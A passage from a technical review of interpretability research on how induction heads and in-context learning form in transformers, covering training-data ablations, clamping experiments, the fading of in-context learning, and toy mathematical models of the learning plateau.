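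Translation and word forms are a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely recur and the scores are almost the same in both settings. The HAPAX model formed the past tense correctly 78.2 percent of the time, against 55.3 percent for the normal model, and the plural 76.6 percent against 63.9. Avoiding the example answers may still help a little, since the normal model sometimes copies one by mistake, but it only rules out a handful of tokens and doesn't provide the knowledge that "go" becomes "went". The results are therefore good evidence that HAPAX models can do abstractive tasks, but it's doubtful that they do them better than normal models. The models also did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples and not just answering from memory.

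### The abilities arrive on the same schedule

The HAPAX model, which never went through the phase change, learned abstractive tasks at about the same time as the normal model. This is evidence against the phase change being a precondition for those tasks. The timing is clearest in two further pairs of training runs with other random seeds. When the answer was kept out of the prompt, both kinds of model scored below 3 percent until step 3,000 and then improved together, whereas the normal models' token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600.

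So even in normal training, the ability to do these tasks without copying appears well after the phase change. Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy in Pythia start to rise earlier, as induction heads formed, but they used ordinary prompts, so some of that rise probably came from label copying.

Function vector heads still formed under HAPAX and still mattered for few-shot accuracy. Removing just two previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, but the same kind of removal lowered the HAPAX model's accuracy much less. This illustrates the problem with removing heads from a finished model, since a model with the same design learned similar abilities while depending on those heads much less.

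### Why token-loss difference jumps

In the normal runs with the extra seeds, the token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats and then settled at 0.42, close to the value Olsson and colleagues found. In the HAPAX runs, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning these models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

This happens because a longer context contains more pairs to copy. Suppose copying would work for 10 percent of tokens at position 50 and 30 percent at position 500, and that it lowers the loss by 2 nats each time it works. When a model learns to copy, its average loss falls by 0.2 nats at position 50 and by 0.6 at position 500, so its token-loss difference rises by 0.4 even though it has learned only one thing. A model that avoids repetition has the opposite problem, because later tokens are more likely to be repeats.

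Şahin and colleagues checked this by recalculating the measure on texts where copying could not have predicted the 50th or the 500th token. There, the normal model's score no longer jumped, and it did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. Olsson and colleagues, who used the measure to date the arrival of in-context learning, therefore seem to have dated the arrival of copying.

The texts selected for the recalculation put a model that copies at a disadvantage. Whenever the current token in these texts has occurred before, an induction head predicts the wrong continuation, as with "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage. A sudden increase in such errors could hide a sudden improvement in some other use of context. The HAPAX model's lower loss on these texts suggests that the errors are real. They would have to offset the improvement almost exactly to leave a smooth curve, though,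 so this explanation is possible but not very likely.

### How much induction was left

HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it. One head still had a high prefix-matching score, and others had moderate scores. Because these scores rose over 1,800 steps, the heads could have formed before abstractive accuracy began to rise at step 3,000. The experiment is good evidence that the abilities do not need the abrupt change or strong copying, but it cannot show that they would develop without any induction.

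A stricter version of HAPAX was meant to get closer to that by also ignoring pairs that were merely similar to earlier ones, such as pairs that differ only in whether "National" has a space before it. Accuracy on repeated random sequences ended 89 percent below the normal model's. But average accuracy on the abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9 percent with ordinary prompts and 12.8 percent with the answer kept out, both below the normal model's. Either the abilities depend somewhat on the remaining copying, or losing 52.5 percent of the training signal hurt the model. There was no randomly masked control at that level, so the results can't separate these explanations. However, translation accuracy improved to 7.9 percent, nearly double the normal model's, which points toward the second explanation.

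Ordinary HAPAX also barely suppresses looser kinds of induction. A translation head like the one in Anthropic's 40-layer model would still be useful at positions that count toward the loss, and heads that copy meanings formed about as well under HAPAX as in normal training. Olsson and colleagues' broadest hypothesis, in which "induction" includes such fuzzy matching, could still be right. The experiment counts against the narrower idea that all the later abilities depend on the burst of literal copying.

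Accuracy was low throughout, which limits what we can conclude from the comparison. The normal model got only 0.7 percent of antonyms and 0.4 percent of Japanese words right, so on some tasks there was hardly any ability to preserve. More demanding kinds of in-context learning, which need larger models, might depend on induction in ways that these tasks don't reveal.

The main 1-billion-parameter results come from one seed. The two extra pairs of runs, which used different hardware and a different number format, showed the same pattern, with eight or nine heads scoring above 0.8 on prefix matching in the normal models and one or two in the HAPAX models. With 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2 percent on the abstractive tasks, and the normal model averaged 23.0 percent. With the answer kept out, the HAPAX model averaged 30.3 percent and the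 normal model 18.4 percent. The main finding has held in four pairs of runs, all with nearly the same design and training text.

### Turning the circuit up and down

Şahin and colleagues decided in advance which tokens an induction head could predict. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, found theirs by measurement. They started with a trained two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads, and calculated how each head responds to each token in the training text:

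susceptibility of head *C* to a token = −covariance(overall loss, loss on that token − overall loss)

The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of the model in which only head *C*'s weights vary. A negative susceptibility means that changes to the head which hurt the model overall tend to hurt it even more on this token. To first order, susceptibilities also predict what would happen to the heads if the token had more weight in training:

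change in the heads = susceptibility matrix × change in the tokens' weights

Inverting the matrix gives the change in the training data that should produce a chosen change in the heads, a method Wang and Murfet call patterning. For the induction circuit, the required change in the data was simple because the matrix's second principal component already contrasts the circuit with the rest of the model. The tokens at one end of that component are mostly repeats, such as later occurrences of a rare biochemical name in an abstract.

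Wang and Murfet then trained new models, weighting these tokens at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount, with four seeds for each setting. With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With double or fourfold weight, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained with the normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with fourfold weighting often had three.

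Previous-token heads also became weaker when repeats no longer counted toward the training loss. In this model, at least, much of their strength seems to have depended on their use in induction. This bears on the earlier guess that models learn the parts of the circuit because they are useful alone, and then connect them.

The suppression was more complete than in the HAPAX models, perhaps because a model with 16 heads has fewer ways to rebuild the circuit, or because tokens chosen by measurement include near-repeats that the exact-pair rule misses. The chosen direction also separates repeats from word endings, so it is not a pure measure of repetition. Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot tasks, which a 3-million-parameter model could hardly do. Their experiment shows that repeats in the training text cause induction heads to form, but not what those heads make possible later.

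### A steady push and a sudden result

If repeats drive the formation of induction heads, the abrupt change might come from an unusual run of repetitive text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the texts responsible in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated each text's effect on one head with an influence function:

influence of text *z* = −(gradient of the loss on *z*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of *f*)

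Here *f* measures how strongly the head promotes the correct copy on artificial repeated sequences, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss as the weights change. A gradient gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each weight. The calculation uses only the head's own weights. The influence is large and positive when learning to predict the text would also make the head better at copying.

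Influence scores are estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining the models. When they ignored the most influential texts, which made up at most about 10 percent of the texts in the period when the heads form, the heads developed late or weakly. When they showed those texts twice, the heads developed sooner. Ignoring or repeating random texts had no such effect. The heads' scores eventually reached similar levels in all cases, so the influential texts mostly affected when the heads formed rather than whether they formed.

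Many of the most influential texts look meaningless to a human reader, including XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, database rows, and one text that repeats "Aczg". Repeated short sequences don't fully explain their influence, because adding other texts with the same repeated pairs and triples, and similar subjects and variety, helped less than adding the influential ones.

Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 steps and found that the influential texts and their scores were spread evenly, not clustered around the abrupt change. They also replaced the influential texts in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14-million-parameter model's training with influential texts from earlier or later. Texts from steps 1,000 to 1,100 and from steps 1,900 to 2,000 both worked better than random replacements. In another run, they ignored a random 95 percent of all texts while the head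 was forming, and its score still rose substantially.

This is strong evidence against a special batch of text as the trigger, which was one possible explanation for the simultaneous changes in Anthropic's models. The training data favor induction almost equally throughout training, so the abruptness has to come from how the model learns. That is consistent with a circuit whose parts are of little use until the others are in place.

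Chen and colleagues interpret the result as steady accumulation, with the change occurring once the model has seen enough tokens. The 95 percent experiment doesn't fit this well. Each Pythia step uses 1,024 texts, so about 51 texts, or roughly 100,000 tokens, were left. If the total number of tokens were decisive, progress should have slowed about twentyfold. It seems more likely that a small sample of text is enough to move the weights in nearly the right direction, and that the number of steps matters more than the number of tokens. This would also fit the fact that models trained with different amounts of text per step go through the change at very different token counts.

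Chen and colleagues also claim to have direct causal evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. When they made the heads form earlier or later, the models' in-context learning score changed with them. But the score compares the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50, so it is similar to token-loss difference, and the HAPAX results suggest that it too mostly measures copying. Extra repetitive text could also teach a model other things that help late in a context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders are possible. Their experiment is good evidence that induction heads and copying increase and decrease together, but it doesn't extend to few-shot tasks with nothing to copy.

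### Repetition across training has the opposite effect

All these experiments concern repetition within one context. Repeating a text across training steps, often thousands of steps apart, seems to weaken induction heads. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of various sizes on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique, with a small set of texts repeated many times. Performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repeats. When 0.1 percent of its data was repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as a model half its size.

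Repeated training data harmed copying far more than prediction in general. When repeats made up 3 percent of training tokens, at the worst number of repeats, models did no better on ordinary test text than models 15 percent smaller. On the first paragraph of Harry Potter pasted 11 times in a row, some did no better than models a third of their size. On average, prefix-matching scores fell to the level of models about 32 percent smaller. The models also got worse at using context more generally, but less so than at copying.

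Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the repeated texts crowds out more general skills, and they give a rough calculation. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half that size about 2.2. If a tenth of the training tokens are repeats and the model memorises them perfectly, it can afford to become as bad as the smaller model on everything else:

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

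That is still lower than 2.0, so training favours the trade-off. The model can't memorise texts that repeat only a few times, and it needs little capacity to memorise a tiny set repeated very often, which would explain why the damage peaks in between. Once the model has memorised a text, it also has little to gain from using its context, since it can already predict what comes next.

The paper treats the joint decline of copying and prefix matching as further evidence that induction heads are the source of in-context learning. That evidence is weak, because copying also got worse in one-layer models, which have no induction heads. For the last three appearances of "Potters" in the Harry Potter paragraph, a one-layer model trained on unique text gave the correct ending a probability above 97 percent, and one trained on repeated data gave it less than 4 percent. Repeated data can therefore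 ruin copying through a mechanism that doesn't involve induction heads. Attempts to trace the damage in a two-layer model to its induction head found no clear evidence either way.

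## Small controlled tasks: which data and which parts produce the jump

Experiments on ordinary text rarely change one thing at a time. When Şahin and colleagues stopped rewarding copying, their models also lost practice at common phrases. The texts that Chen and colleagues repeated could have taught a model other things besides copying. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves, which lets them set how often an item repeats, how many different items there are, and whether copying is the only way to get the right answer. Their models are also small enough to train many times with different parts of the network held fixed. A standard run in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. But a language model learns many things at once from messier data, so it may not behave the same way.

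### Data that reward looking at the context

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt even though they aren't specifically trained to do so. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether properties of the training data produce this ability. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either remember the label, which is in-weights learning, or find the same character in the context and copy its label.

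Two tests separate these strategies. The test of in-context learning shows the model four drawings each of two characters it has never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to the characters. Memory doesn't help, and guessing is right 50 percent of the time. In the test of in-weights learning, the query's character does not appear in the context, so only memory helps, and guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries. The first test measures few-shot accuracy on an extractive task, which an induction head could solve if its matching were loose enough to pair two drawings of the same character.

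Chan and colleagues found that two properties of the data had to be present together. One was burstiness, meaning that items come in clusters. In a bursty sequence, the query's character and one other each appeared three times in the context, so the model could not simply choose the most common label. With more bursty sequences, the model used the context better and memorised less. The other property was a large number of characters, each rare. With 90 percent bursty sequences, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved few-shot accuracy, and rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 improved it further. This makes sense because a rare character gives the model few chances to memorise its label, while a burst puts the label in the context when the model has to predict it.

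Few-shot accuracy also improved when each character had several possible labels but only one was used within each sequence. More surprisingly, it improved when the drawings of a character varied more, apparently because this variation hinders memorising more than it hinders matching.

In these experiments, models that used the context well memorised little. To get both abilities in one model, Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others:

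probability of the character with rank *x* ∝ 1/*x*^α

At α = 0, all characters are equally common and the model relied on context alone. At α = 1, with 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29 percent of the data. The model memorised those ten and still did well on the in-context test. With a much steeper distribution, it stopped using the context. Word frequencies in natural languages follow the same rule, with α close to 1. Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training setup.

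The architecture mattered as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, never did better than guessing on the in-context test, even with the same depth and number of parameters as the transformers.

These results help explain why language models learn to use context without anyone intending it. Names and technical terms are rare overall but recur within a document, like "Dursley" in Harry Potter. Consistent with this, Şahin and colleagues found that far fewer strong induction heads form when copyable repeats don't count toward the loss. But Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for induction heads. The trade-off between memory and context may also be stronger in their task than in language, because both strategies give the same answer on every bursty sequence. In ordinary text, a model can't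 have memorised the name of a new character in a novel.

### Supplying parts of the circuit from the start

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* used a simpler version of the task to find out which steps cause the plateau. The task used 50 characters, with one drawing of each, and five labels. Each sequence showed two labelled characters and then a query that matched one of them. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The models had two layers, with eight heads each and no feed-forward parts.

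The model soon learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the context. It then plateaued at 50 percent accuracy and a loss of 0.69 nats, dividing its prediction between the two. When induction heads formed, the loss dropped to nearly zero and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels not in its training data.

The researchers then trained the model again with the correct result of certain steps supplied at every moment of training, a method they call clamping. If the remaining steps depend on each other, there should still be a plateau. If only one thing is left to learn, the loss should start falling immediately. To keep the circuit simple, they used a version with a single working head in the second layer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports these results:

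| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost the same as with nothing supplied |
| The whole job of the first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | The first layer's job and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
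| The first layer's job and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| The first layer's job and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |

(The paper gives these lengths in iterations. They are probably sequences, because a standard run covered a million sequences in batches of 32, which is only about 31,000 training steps.)

This is the most direct evidence that the circuit arrives suddenly because its parts are of little use without each other. Matching and copying each improve without a noticeable plateau when the rest of the circuit is in place, and the plateau returns when two parts have to develop together. It is less clear that the first layer's job is also learned in a single smooth step, because no clamp in the main analysis left it to be learned alone.

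Supplying one head with attention to the previous token, which researchers often treat as an early sign of the circuit, hardly changed the timing. The head must also pass on information about that token in a form that the next layer can use. Supplying copying shortened the plateau considerably, even though earlier work had mostly regarded it as the easy part.

Increasing the number of characters or labels delayed the drop. More characters slowed only the learning of matching, and more labels slowed only the learning of copying. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in a language model, but they did not test this.

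Clamping also showed that checkpoints can mislead. The researchers took checkpoints from a normal run, supplied perfect matching to each one, and measured how well it copied. Copying seemed to emerge abruptly, although it develops smoothly when matching is supplied throughout training. In a normal run, training does little to improve a head's copying until the head attends to the right label, so copying improves suddenly once matching does. The same could happen to almost any part of a circuit. A sharp rise in a head's score across checkpoints is therefore poor evidence that the part being measured would be learned abruptly on its own.

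### Several heads doing the same job

When all eight heads in the second layer were available, they all became induction heads to some degree. Removing any one except the strongest made almost no difference to accuracy. The model was right about 98 percent of the time whether that layer kept only the strongest head or only the other seven.

The model learned the task even when the researchers trained it with only one of its eight second-layer heads, whichever one they chose, but its loss dropped later than in the full model. The extra heads therefore seem to have made learning faster. There was redundancy in the first layer too, where three previous-token heads each supplied several induction heads.

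Someone who removed heads one at a time from this model, as Olsson and colleagues did from theirs, could easily conclude that none of them mattered much.

### In-context learning can fade

A model can lose its ability to learn from context as training continues, although researchers had generally assumed that the ability would last. Chan and colleagues stopped most of their image-label runs at 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same task but ran most experiments for 50 million steps. Accuracy on the test with random labels rose, peaked and then gradually fell, even though every training sequence was bursty and copying from the context would always have worked. The training loss kept improving during the decline, so a developer could not have detected it from the loss alone.

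Several changes affected how soon and how fast the ability faded:

- Depth made no consistent difference. The peak was lower with 18 layers than with 12.
- Wider models, with longer vectors at each position, peaked higher and declined more slowly.
- More characters raised the peak and slowed the decline. More drawings per character raised the peak at first, but made the decline steeper.
- A skewed distribution with α = 1 delayed the peak and the decline. With α = 2, in-context learning never appeared.
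- A penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation, stopped the decline for as long as the runs lasted. When the penalty was too strong, the decline returned.

Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning and memorisation were competing for space in the model. They trained separate models on data that required only one or the other. Greater width consistently helped with memorisation but not with in-context learning, so wide models probably kept in-context learning for longer because memorisation left more room for it. Penalising large weights only in the attention layers did not prevent the decline in in-context learning, but penalising them in the feed-forward layers or the image encoder reduced it. This also points to competition, since earlier research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what a model memorises.

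In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA, a public language model, but the task still consisted of items and labels. They did not train a language model, and nobody had reported the same decline in one. The public checkpoints give some reason to doubt that the decline happens in ordinary training. In Pythia, prefix-matching scores levelled off or fell slightly after induction heads formed, but few-shot accuracy kept climbing. Language also has a long tail of rare words, one of the conditions that slowed the decline in the small models. More importantly, memory can replace copying in the image task because it eventually gives every right answer, but it can't supply names and facts that are new in each document.

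### A rival strategy that shares parts

It's odd that the model learns to use the context first if it later comes to rely on memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a two-layer attention-only model and found that the strategy that replaced in-context learning still partly depended on the context. The model needed to see the right label somewhere in the context, but it no longer mattered which character the label was next to. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The context lists the options, as in a multiple-choice test, and the model uses memory to pick one.

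Suppose that character X always has the label 24 in training and Y always has 25. The query is X in every row of this table.

| Context | Copying from the context | Multiple choice from memory | Pure memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1 (new labels) | 0 | Guesses | 24 |
| Z 24, Y 25 (right label, wrong character) | Guesses | 24 | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 (labels swapped) | 25 | 24 | 24 |
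| Two other characters with their own labels | Guesses | Guesses | 24 |

The swapped labels show which strategy dominates at any point in training. At first the model mostly gave the copied answer. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences it had both strategies, and it shifted towards the remembered answer until it gave that one most of the time. On the last kind of prompt, the model barely did better than guessing, so it had not memorised the labels well enough to answer without the list of options.

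The two strategies used the same second-layer heads, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. To test this, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced each one's second layer with the one from the end of training. Checkpoints from the end of the initial plateau onward behaved almost exactly as they had with their original second layer.

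Sharing these heads seems to be why in-context learning appeared so early. A model trained on data that only copying could solve, with 12,800 characters, got stuck on a plateau. It learned quickly when given the finished second layer from a model that had ended up with the multiple-choice strategy. That layer might have kept something from its own earlier copying phase, so the researchers repeated the experiment with second layers from a model that could never have solved its training data by copying. These also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Layers taken earlier were not developed enough, and those taken later had probably become too specialised. A model that had fully learned the multiple-choice strategy never went on to learn copying, even on data where copying would have worked.

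So the rival strategy first helped copying and later displaced it. Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying would last if it were as accurate as its rival. They made matching easier by using the same drawing of the character in the context and the query. The model then kept copying to the end of the run. The change also worked in a 12-layer model, although ordinary training at that size had not run long enough for copying to fade completely.

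A second-layer head here stopped behaving like an induction head because its input from the first layer changed, and its own weights hardly mattered to the change. The same may have happened in larger models, for example to some of the Pythia heads whose prefix-matching scores fell, but their attention alone can't show whether it did.

### Markov chains and the pull of a simpler answer

In the image task the model copies one label, but in language a word can be followed by several different words in the same text. A simple way to study this is with a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on chains with two or three symbols. Every sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to estimate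 them from the sequence itself.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0, and the model must give the probability that the next symbol is 1. It could do this in three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sequence | Two possible symbols | 1/2 |
| Symbol frequency | Three of the eight symbols are 1 | 3/8 |
| Pair frequency | The four earlier 0s were followed by 1, 1, 0 and 1 | 3/4 |

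Symbol frequency points in the wrong direction here, because this sequence tends to alternate. It still beats even odds on average, since many chains favour one symbol over the other. The best estimate is slightly more cautious than the pair frequency, because four observations are weak evidence:

estimate = (times the symbol followed the current one + 1) / (times anything followed the current one + number of symbols)

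This gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3. In a long sequence, the correction makes almost no difference.

An induction circuit can compute the pair frequency. If the induction head divides its attention equally among the four symbols that followed an earlier 0, three quarters of its attention falls on 1s. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, and they saw its two attention patterns in the trained models.

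The researchers compared the models' predictions during training with those of each method. The models first gave every symbol equal probability, soon came close to predicting from symbol frequency, and stayed there for a long plateau before switching rapidly to pair frequency. Models with one layer never made the switch. When each symbol depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer added a fourth stage, based on the frequency of triples. Models with one head per layer got no further than pairs.

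Learning symbol frequency first might help a model learn pair frequency or delay it. To find out, Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which every symbol is equally common in the long run, so counting single symbols is useless. These models learned pair frequency much faster, with hardly any plateau, and could apply it to the original chains. The researchers first wrote that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one, and a workshop version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* drops the "may". The more cautious wording seems right. In a chain with two equally common symbols, both must have the same probability of repeating, so one number describes the whole chain instead of two. Some of the faster learning could come from this simpler data.

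The researchers also worked out the first two training steps in a simplified model. The first step moves the second layer toward correct matching, but pushes the first layer to attend to the current symbol, as counting symbols requires. Attention to the previous symbol dominates only at the second step. In the image task, by contrast, learning the rival strategy produced second-layer heads that copying could use. Whether an easier solution speeds up or delays a better one may depend on whether the two need the same parts.

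The Markov results may not apply directly to language, because the order of learning differs. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a language model formed previous-token heads before induction heads, probably because previous-token heads also help with ordinary prediction. In a Markov chain, the previous symbol doesn't help predict the next one once the transition probabilities and the current symbol are known, so the first layer doesn't learn until the second can use its output. The plateau may therefore be longer in Markov chains than in text.

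The tasks also differ in whether models can memorise the training data. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. Each training sequence came from a new chain, so their models could not memorise particular chains, and the competition that made copying fade in the image task could not arise.

### Tasks where the model must infer the rule

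After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", the answer "Rome" is neither in the prompt nor obtainable by counting. The model has to work out that the task is to name capitals and then recall Italy's. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this problem by adapting a task that Reddy had used to analyse the plateau mathematically. They had 64 kinds of item, 32 labels and three tasks, each with its own random assignment of labels to items. Each prompt contained four items labelled according to one task, followed by a query item that was not among them. The model had to store all three sets of labels in its weights and use the examples to determine which set applied.

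A two-layer model with one head per layer and a small feed-forward network at the end improved in three jumps, each with its own circuit.

| Accuracy reached | First layer | Second layer | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | The query alone |
| About 75% | Query attends to the example labels | Query attends to itself | The query and the labels |
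| 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the example labels | The query and the complete examples |

The first plateau is easy to understand, since a model that ignores the examples has to guess which of three tasks applies. On the second, the model uses the labels without knowing which item each belongs to. Minegishi and colleagues explain how this can help in a simplified case with two tasks, where each task gives every item a different label and no item has the same label in both tasks. The query then has two possible answers, one from each task. If either of them is already in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other answer must be right. With *K* items and four examples, their formula simplifies to

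accuracy = 1/2 + 2/(*K* − 1)

This gives 79 percent for 8 items, 63 percent for 16 and 56 percent for 32. Models restricted to this circuit matched the predictions closely. With more items, elimination helps less often and the second plateau falls toward the first, which would explain why models with 128 or 256 items went straight from the first stage to the last. Elimination was probably not the only clue in the main experiment, because random assignment makes some labels more common in one task than in another. The HAPAX models seem to have used a similar elimination when none of the examples had the right answer.

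The final circuit partly resembles an induction circuit. Its first layer combines each item with the label after it, much as a previous-token head does, but its second layer uses several examples to identify the task instead of copying one label. If language models develop a similar circuit, those that already have previous-token heads might learn it faster, but the experiment doesn't test this because its models never learned to copy first. It does show that when copying is never useful, a model can learn to infer the task without first learning to copy. This fits the HAPAX finding that abstractive abilities can develop without the burst of literal copying.

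Minegishi and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the examples in a prompt, and accuracy on these prompts rose when the second circuit formed. They suggest that large language models may have similar circuits, which would explain an earlier finding that such models lose little few-shot accuracy when the example labels are random. This is plausible, but their only check in a language model was limited. They gave GPT-2 XL film reviews labelled by sentiment. Labels attended to their reviews mostly in early layers, and the query attended to the labels mostly in middle and later layers. This pattern matches the final circuit, but an ordinary induction circuit would produce much the same one. GPT-2 XL was also already trained, so the check couldn't show whether its circuits formed in stages.

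The clean jumps also depended on having one head per layer. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly. One head learned to use the query alone while the other moved toward using the complete examples, and attention measurements showed that this second head still passed abruptly through the label-only circuit. Language models have hundreds of heads or more, so many abrupt internal changes could overlap without showing up in any accuracy curve. Induction heads may be unusual mainly because copying helps predict so many tokens at once that their formation visibly changes the loss.

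## Mathematical accounts of the plateau and the drop

Several researchers have written equations for the idea that each part of the circuit is of little use without the others. These equations also predict how long the plateau should last and which part should develop first. To keep the equations solvable, the researchers study models and data far simpler than a language model and the text it is trained on.

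### Two weights multiplied together

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. Its output is their product, and the right answer is always 1:

loss = ½(1 − *ab*)²

The two weights could stand for two parts of the induction circuit, such as matching and copying. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. With very small steps, this gives

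rate of change of *a* = *b*(1 − *ab*)

rate of change of *b* = *a*(1 − *ab*)

The speed at which *a* learns is therefore proportional to *b*, and the reverse. If both weights are 0.01, each one learns at about 1 percent of the speed it would have if the other were already at 1. Weights that start out equal stay equal, and their product *s* then obeys

rate of change of *s* = 2*s*(1 − *s*)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes how an infection spreads through a population. At first *s* grows exponentially, but if it starts from a tiny value, the growth isn't visible for a long time. Starting from *s* = 0.0001, the product takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 10 percent of its final value and only 2.2 more to reach 90 percent. (The learning rate determines how many training steps make up one unit.) Starting from 0.00000001, it takes about 8.1 units to reach 10 percent but still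 only 2.2 more to reach 90 percent, so a smaller starting value lengthens the plateau without making the drop less steep.

With three weights, the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)², and each weight learns at a speed proportional to the product of the other two. If all three equal *a*, then

rate of change of *a* = *a*²(1 − *a*³)

In the two-weight model, a small weight grows in proportion to its size, so the wait before the drop increases with the logarithm of one over the starting size. With three weights, it grows in proportion to the square of its size, so the wait is much longer, roughly one over the starting size.

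| Weights multiplied | Starting value of each | Wait until the product reaches 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 98 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 9,998 | 2.0 |

If one of two weights is fixed at 1, the other starts rising immediately. If one of three is fixed at 1, a plateau remains but is much shorter. The clamping experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* showed roughly this pattern. A part with some other use can shorten the plateau in the same way, because it will already be large when the circuit needs it. Copying and attention to the previous token both have other uses in ordinary text, so the three-weight model probably exaggerates the delay in language models.

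### Why long contexts are harder

If both weights in the two-weight model start at exactly zero, neither changes. Attention heads don't have this problem, because softmax gives every position some weight. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so in a context of *n* tokens the correct token gets about 1/*n* of it, which is a weak signal but enough to start learning. The length of the plateau therefore depends on context length as well as the initial weights.

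The match score of 5 that gave the right position 0.98 of the attention among four positions gives it only 0.23 among 500. To get half the attention among *n* positions, the right one needs a score of ln(*n* − 1), which is 1.1 for 4 positions and 6.2 for 500. A finished head therefore needs only a moderately higher score in a long context.

Learning is much harder to start in a longer context. If the right position has attention weight *w*, a small increase in its score raises *w* at the rate *w*(1 − *w*). At the start of training, when attention is spread evenly, this rate is 0.19 for 4 positions and 0.002 for 500. Training changes the score in proportion to its effect on the output, so the first update is about 94 times smaller in the longer context. The clamping experiments used contexts of only five positions, where this effect would hardly show.

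### Copying develops first

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied which part of the circuit develops first. They generated text from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, but in each sequence a particular output character always followed each of a few trigger characters. In one sequence "b" might follow every "a", and in another "q" might. After a trigger's first occurrence, a model can predict the output character reliably only by looking back at what followed that trigger earlier. A two-layer transformer did this with over 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent.

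The researchers froze most of the model at random values and trained only three matrices, one for each part of the circuit: attending to the previous token, matching, and copying. They then kept some of these frozen for the first 300 steps. While the copying matrix was frozen, the other two learned nothing. The copying matrix learned the right associations even when it was trained alone, although the model's predictions stayed poor. Matching was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than previous-token attention was with the matching matrix frozen.

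This order makes sense because an untrained induction head averages over the whole context. If "Mrs Dursley" occurred earlier and the current token is "Mrs", that average includes "Dursley" but leaves out most of the vocabulary. Making every word in the context a little more likely therefore improves prediction slightly, so the model learns to copy. Once it can copy, attending to the right word improves prediction further, so it learns to match. Once it can match, improving the previous-token part also helps.

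Bietti and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps are enough to build the circuit. But in the proof they train one matrix per step, in an order chosen in advance, so the freezing experiments are better evidence that the parts develop in this order.

### A partial answer that starts the process

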